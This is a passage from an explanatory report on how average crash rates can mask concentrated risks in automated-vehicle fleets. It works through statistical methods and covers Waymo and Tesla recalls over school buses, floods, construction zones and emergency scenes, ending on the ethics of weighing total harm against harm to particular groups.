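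Once people own the car, the brakes work whether or not they use the automation. In the example, owners could reduce their risk from 90 to 70 by leaving the automation off, but the advertised 10 percent improvement would give them no reason to do so. Leaving it off would also benefit pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say in whether it is on.

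## How does a good average hide dangerous behaviour in particular conditions?

A fleet can be far more dangerous than human drivers in one condition and still have a good total, because that condition may contribute only a small part of all harm. Suppose a share *p* of the harm that human drivers cause happens in one condition, such as near stopped school buses. Over the same miles, an automated fleet causes *k* times as much harm as human drivers in that condition and *r* times as much everywhere else. Its total harm relative to human driving is:

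**T = (1 − p) × r + p × k**

The share *p* is a share of the harm human drivers cause, not of the miles driven. In the invented table of three driving conditions, driving near stopped school buses made up 1 percent of miles but 10 percent of that harm, so *p* = 0.1. The fleet caused three times as much harm as human drivers there and 30 percent as much elsewhere, so T = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.57, the same 43 percent reduction as before.

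Solving for *k* gives the danger that a given total can hide:

**k = (T − (1 − p) × r) ÷ p**

| Share of human drivers' harm in the condition (p) | Fleet's relative harm elsewhere (r) | k if the total is half that of human drivers | k if the total equals that of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 3 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 300 | 800 |
| 1% | 0.8 | not possible | 21 |

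With p at 1 percent and r at 0.2, the fleet can be about 30 times as dangerous as human drivers in the condition and still halve total harm. Its overall advantage disappears only when it is about 80 times as dangerous. The last row shows that the total masks less danger in the condition when the fleet's advantage elsewhere is smaller. Better performance in ordinary driving therefore makes the total less useful for detecting such a problem.

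Sorting the fleet's crashes by condition makes the extreme cases easy to spot. At k = 30, a condition that causes 1 percent of human drivers' harm causes about 60 percent of the fleet's. A moderate excess is harder to spot. At k = 3, the same condition causes 13 percent of the fleet's harm, and the total rises only from 0.20 to 0.23.

### How many miles does a rare condition need?

If a condition makes up 1 percent of a fleet's miles, the developer has to drive 100 miles to get one mile of evidence about it. By the zero-event rule, the developer needs 222 million miles without a death to show that the fleet's death rate is below one per 74 million miles. Showing the same for the condition alone takes about 22 billion fleet miles. At Waymo's current 3.5 million miles a week, that would take about 120 years.

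This assumes that human drivers have the same death rate in the condition as elsewhere. If the condition accounted for 1 percent of miles but 10 percent of deaths, 2.2 billion fleet miles would be enough, because the mileage needed depends on how many deaths human drivers would have had there.

Detecting a serious problem takes less driving than ruling one out, especially with milder crashes. The table uses Waymo's 271 million miles and assumes a condition that accounts for 1 percent of human drivers' crashes at every severity, in which the fleet is three times as dangerous as human drivers. The problem counts as detected if the fleet records so many events that one only as dangerous as human drivers would reach that number less than 5 percent of the time.

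| Outcome | Expected from human drivers, all conditions | Expected from human drivers, this condition | Chance of detecting the threefold risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 10 | over 99% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Death | 3.7 | 0.04 | 10% |

Injury crashes would almost certainly reveal this problem, but only to somebody who knew the human crash rate in the condition.

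### Risk hot spots and risk transfer

Koopman calls a pattern of incidents with an identified common feature a *risk hot spot*. He lists five kinds that automated cars might have. The right-hand column below adds a possible way to measure each.

| Kind of hot spot | Examples | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Broken traffic rules | Running red lights, driving the wrong way | Violations per red light or one-way street encountered |
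| Harm to a vulnerable group | Pedestrians, children, construction workers | Injuries in the group, compared with those human drivers would cause |
| One design flaw | Driving into flood water | Failures per encounter with the triggering condition |
| No added caution in high-risk places | Playgrounds, school zones, crash scenes | Speed and distance from people, compared with careful human drivers |
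| Risk pushed onto others | Stopping in a lane and blocking a fire engine | Minutes of delay to emergency vehicles |

Several of these can occur without a crash, and Koopman counts them as safety problems all the same.

A fleet can still be safer than human drivers in its hot spots. If half of a very safe fleet's few crashes happen while reversing, reversing is a hot spot, even though human drivers may have more reversing crashes per mile. Only comparison with a baseline can reveal risk transfer, in which an identifiable group ends up worse off.

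The masking formula also applies to groups of people, with *p* as the group's share of the harm. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 of the roughly 40,000 people killed on American roads in 2022 were pedestrians, so *p* is 0.19. With *r* = 0 and *k* = 3, the total is 0.56. Overall deaths would fall by 44 percent, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year.

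Anyone with the data can check whether such an exchange is happening by calculating *k* for each group, though whether it could ever be acceptable is a moral question. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had (87 fewer), 86 percent fewer involving cyclists (56 fewer) and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists (36 fewer). These figures imply that Waymo's vehicles had about seven, nine and eight such crashes respectively, with values of *k* between 0.07 and 0.18. There is no sign of risk transfer onto any of the three groups as a whole, but seven pedestrian crashes provide very little evidence about smaller groups, such as children or people who use wheelchairs.

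Measuring harm separately for passengers, pedestrians and other groups is especially important for robotaxis. An empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure, so total injuries can stay the same even if robotaxis injure more pedestrians. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that the automated car had no passenger in 52 percent of driverless crashes.

### Comparing rates and crash types

The most direct way to look for conditions in which a fleet is especially dangerous is to calculate a separate crash rate for each condition, which statisticians call stratification. This requires knowing how many miles the fleet and human drivers each drove in each condition, and those figures are often missing.

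Sorting crashes by type instead of condition avoids this difficulty, because analysts can divide the count for each type by the same total mileage. Waymo's researchers did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), using crash types derived from databases of human crashes. These types allow comparison with human drivers, but a failure peculiar to automated cars may have no type of its own. If a robotaxi sometimes freezes in the middle of a junction, the resulting crashes could be spread across several types and not stand out in any of them.

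For companies that don't publish their mileage, analysts can compare only the mix of crashes. If a type of crash makes up a larger share of the fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the ratio of the two shares is:

**share ratio = k ÷ T**

Here *k* and *T* compare crash rates rather than harm. In the insurance institute's study, as reported by Carrier Management (2026), Waymo had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 68 percent fewer total crashes per mile than human drivers. The share ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.32, or 0.47. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives a range of 0.19 to 0.56 for this ratio for driverless cars from all companies.

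A fleet with a share ratio above one can still be safer than human drivers. If its total crash rate is a fifth of theirs, a type of crash with three times its usual share happens 40 percent less often per mile.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at a similar place and time. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated vehicles (95 percent interval 2.6 to 10.8), and the odds that the vehicle was turning were about twice as high. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light may interfere with the sensors.

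But the 5.25 figure comes from comparing crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so it describes the mix of crashes rather than their rate. If a fleet crashed a fifth as often as human drivers overall, that figure would mean roughly as many twilight crashes per mile as human drivers have. In the unmatched data, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of crashes involving automated or partially automated vehicles (3.5 percent) than of those involving human-driven ones (4.9 percent). The result is a good reason to measure crash rates in twilight, but it doesn't show that automated cars are more dangerous then.

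The definition of a crash can also create a hot spot. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* at first found that reversing crashes had 10.3 times their usual share among driverless cars, and sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction had 2.2 times theirs. The severity threshold included any crash after which a vehicle was towed, and companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the full set of federal reports, 791 crashes led to a tow for the automated car alone, and 159 to a tow for the other vehicle. When the analysis counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained above the threshold, and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34.

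### Near misses, violations and clusters

Counting near misses and broken rules can reveal the conditions in which a system is dangerous much sooner than counting injuries. If one mistake in a hundred injures somebody, a developer who counts injuries has to drive about a hundred times as far to collect as many events as one who counts mistakes.

To count near misses, engineers need to measure how close road users came to crashing. A common measure is *time to collision*, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) classes a scenario as dangerous if such a measure crosses a chosen threshold at any point. The paper then measures how much of the whole space of possible scenarios is dangerous, without weighting each scenario by how often it occurs. A crash rate applies those weights,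 so rare scenarios hardly affect it.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one car mishandles a single scenario that makes up 1 percent of driving, and another mishandles ten scenarios that each make up 0.01 percent. If every failure is equally likely to cause a crash, the first car has ten times the crash rate, but the second has ten times as many dangerous scenarios. The results aren't equivalent for these two cars, so the paper's theorem that the methods give approximately equivalent results for highly automated vehicles must depend on how each car's failures are spread. An unweighted measure is useful for finding neglected conditions, but it can't replace the crash rate, because it counts a scenario that happens every day the same as one that happens once a decade.

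Near-miss counts can leave out cases where the car failed to detect the hazard. A car that passes within a hand's breadth of a cyclist it didn't detect may log nothing unusual, so developers need to check the logs against other recordings. Violation counts usually lack a human baseline, since nobody records every rolling stop by human drivers. They can show that a fleet keeps breaking a rule, but not whether it does so more often than people do.

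Engineers can look for clusters of incidents without a human baseline. Suppose 20 incidents occur among 100 equally busy junctions. If they are spread at random, there is about a 10 percent chance that some junction will have three or more, but only about a 0.4 percent chance that one will have four or more. Four incidents at one junction are therefore worth investigating. The junction may be badly designed, and human drivers may crash there too. Engineers can look for clusters in time in the same way, for instance just after a software update.

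Searching for shared features in written crash reports is less reliable, because the companies write the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to classify them. In 26 crashes, structured data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. It tended to follow the company's description, despite instructions to go by the contact alone. Such a classification could hide a pattern of automated cars running into others.

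### Measuring how concentrated the risk is

A developer can also publish a measure of spread beside the average. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose one for software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as financial transactions. In their framework, a language model scores the risk of an action from 0 to 1 in each context, with people reviewing uncertain cases. A weighted average of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, gives the overall risk, which they call gamma. They then calculate the weighted standard deviation of the scores, σ, and a concentration coefficient:

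**C = 200 × σ**

Suppose an action scores 0.05 in nine contexts and 0.95 in a tenth, all with equal weight. Gamma, the average expressed as a percentage, is 14, and under the paper's sample thresholds anything below 30 is low enough for automatic approval. But C, which measures how much the scores vary, is 54. An action that scored 0.14 in every context would have the same gamma and a C of zero. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the average is low and the variance is high.

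The coefficient helps less when the dangerous context is rare. If that context carries only 1 percent of the weight, gamma falls to 5.9 and C to 18. The average then barely reflects the dangerous context, and the coefficient still reflects it, but weakly. A simpler safeguard would be to report the highest score as well, since it doesn't depend on the weights. Neither figure helps with a context that nobody scored. The scores are also a model's judgements, not observed frequencies of harm.

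### Monitoring by scenario

In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,477 federal reports of automated-car crashes to predict how badly people would be hurt. They conclude that oversight should move from counting total events towards monitoring scenarios. Repeated low-speed contacts while parking, for example, raise different concerns from repeated conflicts with moving road users. They also conclude that crash records should preserve details such as each party's movement, the speed limit and the lighting.

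In Li and colleagues' model, the predicted chance of a minor injury averaged 13.5 percent, but rose to 38.7 percent when the other party was a pedestrian, a cyclist or another exposed road user. The chance of a moderate or worse injury was about 1 percent at speed limits up to 35 mph and 2.7 percent at 50 mph or more. These results show where a crash is likely to do more harm, but not where automated cars crash more often than human drivers, because the study had no mileage data and no human comparison. The model correctly identified none of the moderate or worse injuries, since there were so few to learn from. The case for monitoring scenarios is sensible, but Li and colleagues infer it from their findings and did not test whether such monitoring finds problems sooner.

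Testing before release can gather evidence on rare conditions much faster than ordinary driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that exposes a vehicle to both natural and deliberately difficult traffic. Engineers estimate the overall crash rate by *importance sampling*, which means they present dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving and then give them less weight in the result. If a condition makes up 1 percent of real driving but half of the test, each test mile yields 50 times as much evidence about it. Engineers also use the method to report the types and severity of crashes and to look for unpredicted failures. The results depend on how realistic the artificial traffic is, and it may lack whatever makes the real condition dangerous.

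### Enough slices will always include a bad one

Anyone who divides a crash record into enough slices will find one that looks bad, even if the fleet is equally safe everywhere. Five cities, three kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather and ten manoeuvres make 600 slices. Suppose human drivers would be expected to have one crash in each slice, and the fleet's crash rate is a fifth of theirs in every slice. The fleet would have at least one crash in about 18 percent of the slices, so it would look at least as dangerous as human drivers in more than 100 of them.

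The insurance institute's study found a crash rate in Austin 4 percent above that of human drivers, which could be this kind of chance result. If Waymo's true rate were 68 percent lower everywhere, there would still be a 7 percent chance of seeing no improvement in a city where human drivers would have had three crashes. The difference in Austin could equally be real, and only more miles there can show which explanation is right.

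Statistical tests on each slice reduce the problem but do not remove it. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99 percent.

The simplest remedy is to name a small number of groups before looking at the data, such as pedestrians, school buses, construction sites and emergency scenes. Fixing the groups in advance also stops a developer from merging a group with poor results into others until the problem disappears, and a critic from dividing the data until a problem turns up.

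Analysts who test several groups can correct for the number of comparisons. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each must meet a threshold of 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent. This makes analysts more likely to miss a real problem. In a condition where human drivers would have had ten injury crashes, the correction raises the number of crashes needed for an alarm from 17 to 21, and the chance of detecting a doubled risk falls from 81 to 48 percent.

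A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. A rate of 10 percent seems reasonable for a developer's internal screening, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation but a missed hot spot may lead to a death. The stricter correction makes more sense for a public claim that a fleet endangers a particular group.

Neither correction removes bias from a comparison. Abdel-Aty and Ding's twilight result has a p-value below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But there is still doubt about what the odds ratio measures.

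Groups named in advance also leave out dangerous conditions that nobody expected, which are the main worry in an open environment. Analysts can search the existing record for conditions that look dangerous and then test each one on new miles. Because they did not use the new data to choose the condition, a test of a single condition needs no correction for the hundreds they searched. But testing a rare condition may take years, and the developer will probably have changed the software by then.

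An engineer who can reproduce a failure and trace its cause doesn't have to wait for such a test. If a simulated car repeatedly drives past a stop arm because of an identifiable error, the error is real no matter how many other situations the engineer checked first. Koopman and Widen imagine a series of crashes at emergency scenes that forces a manufacturer to update its software before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse there. The crashes alone would justify the repair, but the manufacturer would need crash rates to claim that its cars had been safer than human drivers at such scenes all along.

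## What has happened when vehicle fleets failed repeatedly in one kind of situation?

When automated vehicles have failed repeatedly in one kind of situation, US regulators have usually acted on the pattern of incidents, regardless of the fleet's overall crash record. Since December 2025, Waymo has had to recall its software over how its vehicles handled school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, although its own figures show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

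### What counts as a defect in US law

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. NHTSA, which enforces the Act, usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects reports of similar failures. It may then do a more detailed engineering analysis and can order a recall, though manufacturers usually issue one first. For a driverless fleet, a recall may just involve the company updating the software in its own cars. If the failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked.

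In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about broken truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use can establish a defect, even if nobody has identified the engineering cause. To decide what number is significant, the court looked at how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. It did not compare the total harm caused by different vehicles.

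NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's net safety record against a defect. If a car's airbags can explode, the manufacturer has to replace them even if the car's excellent brakes prevent more deaths than the airbags cause. The agency can also act before anyone is hurt, because the legal test is risk.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus problem arose because its cars have to stop for school buses but are also designed to avoid holding up *priority vehicles*, a group that includes school buses. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

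| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the faulty release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a bus after a remote assistant's mistake |
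| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA learned from a news report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had passed a stopped school bus. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident and no crashes. But the agency considered earlier incidents likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

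Waymo found the cause by monitoring how often its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. In October 2025 its engineers investigated a rise in that rate and traced it to the August release. At the end of the month, a company safety committee decided to send out the fix without waiting for the next scheduled update.

In a letter in NHTSA's file, the Austin Independent School District counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. According to Waymo's recall report, the company only started installing the fix on 5 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software.

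That can't explain the violations in December and January. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Ten of them therefore happened in the ten weeks after Waymo's letter. Thanksgiving and the winter holidays left perhaps seven or eight weeks of school in that time, so the rate was still close to 1.5 per school week. Ten cases are too few to rule out a substantial improvement, but the district had little reason to think the fix had worked.

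At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

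The software fix did nothing to prevent a mistake by a remote assistant. Some of the violations in Atlanta may have had other causes too. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the city's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, while The Straits Times gives six. The fault in the August release can't have caused any violations that happened before that release.

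### Did the fix work, and were the cars worse than people?

NHTSA opened its recall query because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, says the agency kept the total confidential. Without the total and the dates, we can't tell whether violations became more or less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. The fleet's weekly mileage also grew from about 2 million to 3.5 million. Depending on how much of that year NHTSA's count covers, most incidents could have come after the fix even if a Waymo car had become much less likely to pass a given bus.

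We don't know how often the cars encountered stopped buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said the fleet safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If we assume 3,000 encounters with stopped buses and three violations in a week, the cars would fail once in a thousand encounters.

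We would also need the same rate for human drivers. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. People break this law too, but we can't tell how often from one incident. Waymo's safety board looked at information about how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Without a published comparison, nobody outside the company can say whether its cars were more dangerous around school buses than human drivers.

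To put the recall in context, Waymo said that it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but it accepted that its cars should behave better around school buses (quoted in Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and repeated the request in January. Waymo's aggregate record was good throughout, but the pattern of violations prompted the fix, the recall and the federal investigations.

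A separate incident shows why a comparison with human drivers may not settle whether a car behaved well. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its model predicted an impact at about 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver. If those figures are right, the impact had about four-fifths less energy than it would have had with the modelled driver. But a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared, and NHTSA is also investigating how the car was meant to behave near a school at drop-off time.

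### Waymo and flooded roads

A single incident prompted the recall over flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

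Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. In the school bus case, it decided on a recall ten weeks after the first known incident. The faster response makes sense because a single event made the danger obvious. A car that detects deep water and drives in anyway can drown its passengers, which is reason enough to stop it without calculating a crash rate.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for four years and more than 200 million driverless miles before the incident that led to the recall. Waymo's crash record could look excellent during that time because its cars seldom met deep water on fast roads. The car in San Antonio was empty and nobody was hurt, so the incident did not add to the fleet's injury count.

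Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. It changed the cars' maps and kept the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA replied that the permanent remedy was still in development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

One month after the San Antonio incident, a storm in Atlanta showed the weakness of this approach. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how Rachael Knudsen, who makes videos for the paper, spent two and a half hours on a journey that should have taken 20 minutes. Her robotaxi got stuck in water three times. It first pulled into a flooded car park, then drove into a flooded street at normal speed, and finally took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Remote staff had to reverse it out twice.

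Waymo said the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood advisory, though the company also uses other weather information. The restrictions could keep cars away from floods that Waymo anticipated, but a car that met an unexpected flood still had to recognise the danger and stop. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about what its cars would do if a burst water main flooded a road.

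Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and, over the following days, in five other southern cities. It said that only one car in Atlanta had needed recovery and that a handful of others had been delayed. The incidents alone prompted the recall and the suspensions. People also drive into floods, but there is no comparison of how often they and Waymo's cars do so when they reach a flooded road.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones

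In the construction-zone case, a regulator banned a whole type of driving while the fleet's crash rate was falling. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and in the San Francisco Bay Area seven times on 18 May. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in quick succession when they meet the same misleading arrangement of cones.

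Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the school buses, following one safety rule could cause a car to break another.

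The problem returned after the service resumed. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department says the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

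California's DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but it restricted its freeway service in other states too. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data. Crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but the fleet had also grown.

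Waymo's published comparison with human drivers would have done little to help the DMV, since it covers only surface streets, and a good record there doesn't show that the cars are safe around freeway workers. But the construction-zone incidents don't show that Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do. Nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed through correctly, or how often people drive through them incorrectly.

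Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and didn't always stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Earlier cases

Robotaxis were already getting in the way of emergency crews when only a few hundred of them were on the road. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents, such as robotaxis blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. A delayed fire engine doesn't count as a robotaxi crash, even if somebody dies because it arrives late, so this harm couldn't appear in the companies' crash records.

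In August 2023, a state commission allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to expand their paid services in the city despite the fire department's objections. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Regulators responded much faster to the crash than to dozens of reports of obstruction. The fire department's count doesn't show whether robotaxis obstructed its crews more often per mile than human drivers did.

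Tesla deliberately programmed early versions of its Full Self-Driving software to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph if the car detected nobody nearby and certain other conditions were met. In early 2022, after meeting with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature, although it knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. No aggregate record showed harm, and NHTSA didn't need to count incidents to find a pattern, because the software was designed to break the same law every time the conditions were met. The feature was unacceptable even though many human drivers also roll through stop signs.

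NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier crash or other incident. The investigation initially covered 11 crashes, with 17 injuries and one death.

Tesla's published figures at the time showed fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it, and a small advantage remained after Goodall corrected for road type. The crashes at emergency scenes still prompted the investigation. They didn't establish that Autopilot was worse than human drivers at those scenes, since people also hit stopped emergency vehicles and nobody knew how many such scenes cars had passed safely with Autopilot on.

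The investigation grew to cover whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and controls, though it didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis. In April 2024, the agency opened a recall query because crashes had continued after the update. As in the school-bus case, it was still unclear after a remedy for one identified weakness whether the dangerous behaviour would stop.

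### A fleet that is worse overall but has no identifiable defect

NHTSA's approach works well when failures resemble one another, but it could miss a fleet that is somewhat worse than human drivers at everything. Suppose human drivers would have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on a fleet's routes (the benchmark Waymo uses), and the fleet's rate is 30 percent higher. Over 10 million miles, the fleet would have about 49 injury crashes, compared with 38 for human drivers. If the 11 extra crashes all had different causes, an investigator could read every report without finding a pattern.

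The total would be a warning, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would have only about a 4 percent chance of 49 or more crashes. But an investigator would need to know the mileage to recognize the warning, and most companies don't publish theirs. NHTSA can demand such data once it is investigating a suspected defect, as it did when it asked Waymo about encounters with school buses, but it may never have a reason to open an investigation if no pattern is visible.

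More driving would make the excess certain but wouldn't make the defect easier to identify. Over 100 million miles, the fleet would have about 490 injury crashes instead of 377, far too many to blame on chance. NHTSA could argue that the whole automated driver was the defective part. The General Motors decision partly supports that argument, because it lets the agency show a defect from a record of failures without identifying the cause. But the truck wheels in that case all failed in the same way, and the Act doesn't specify a crash rate that an automated driver has to meet.

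A suitable remedy would also be hard to find. Waymo could change the rule that made its cars pull away from school buses, but fixing any one weakness in a fleet with hundreds of small ones would barely change its crash rate. NHTSA might have to seek the withdrawal of the whole system, though it could not cite any single failure as the reason. This is most likely with a fleet whose risk is heavy-tailed, because most of its crashes would come from events that have each happened only once.

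## Does a lower total of harm excuse a bad pattern?

US regulators demand a remedy when a fleet keeps failing in one kind of situation, even if the fleet prevents injuries overall. Whether they are right depends partly on what the lower total of harm is used to justify. It can justify keeping an imperfect fleet on the road without justifying a decision to leave the fault unrepaired.

### The lives lost by waiting

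In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, make the case for judging by total harm. They compared allowing wide use of automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Over 30 years, early release saved more lives under every set of conditions they explored, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 15 years, it saved more lives under nearly all of those conditions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

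Releasing automated cars early would save relatively few lives at first. If cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers drove a tenth of all American miles, they would prevent about 400 of roughly 40,000 deaths a year. Larger savings depend on the cars improving faster once they are widely used. If early release let automated cars that are 90 percent safer than people take over all driving five years sooner, it would prevent 180,000 deaths compared with five more years of human driving. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could match early release only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

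Their argument includes deaths that nobody will ever connect to the delay, and any serious objection has to account for them too. But it compares release dates, and a company that can repair a known fault in a few weeks faces a different choice from one deciding whether to wait years for a much better car. Safer cars may also fail to reduce total harm. Koopman points out that cheap automated travel may increase the distance people cover, and if cars are 10 percent safer per mile, an 11 percent rise in miles cancels the gain.

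Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, object that Kalra and Groves's comparison of overall deaths obscures who dies. People who end up with more risk may not have agreed to it.

### Two thought experiments

Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, and every car that hits one is speeding and has just run a red light. He expects news of these deaths to overshadow news of the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks it should.

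Koopman and Widen quote a less extreme example from Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall suggests that the public may not accept this, even though the cars save 900 lives on balance.

One could keep a single total but give some deaths more weight than others. The weighted total would rule out Goodall's fleet only if a pedestrian's death counted more than ten times as much as an occupant's, and Koopman's only if a child's death counted more than four times as much as the average road death today. Koopman opposes any such weighting because it would still let one group's gain offset another group's loss.

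Public outrage doesn't prove that operating a fleet is wrong, and Koopman's example combines several possible objections: the victims are children, their risk has gone up, and the cars are breaking the law. Two moral theories help separate these objections. A *utilitarian* considers only total benefit and harm. A *contractualist*, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, asks whether people could justify the policy to each person it affects. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's, so small gains to many people don't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one.

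Contractualists disagree about whether to assess a person's complaint before or after the harm occurs. If they look at the loss of the person who eventually dies, they may have to forbid ordinary driving, since it kills some people for the convenience of others. Many therefore look at the risk each person faces before anybody knows who will be hit. The comparisons below also use that risk.

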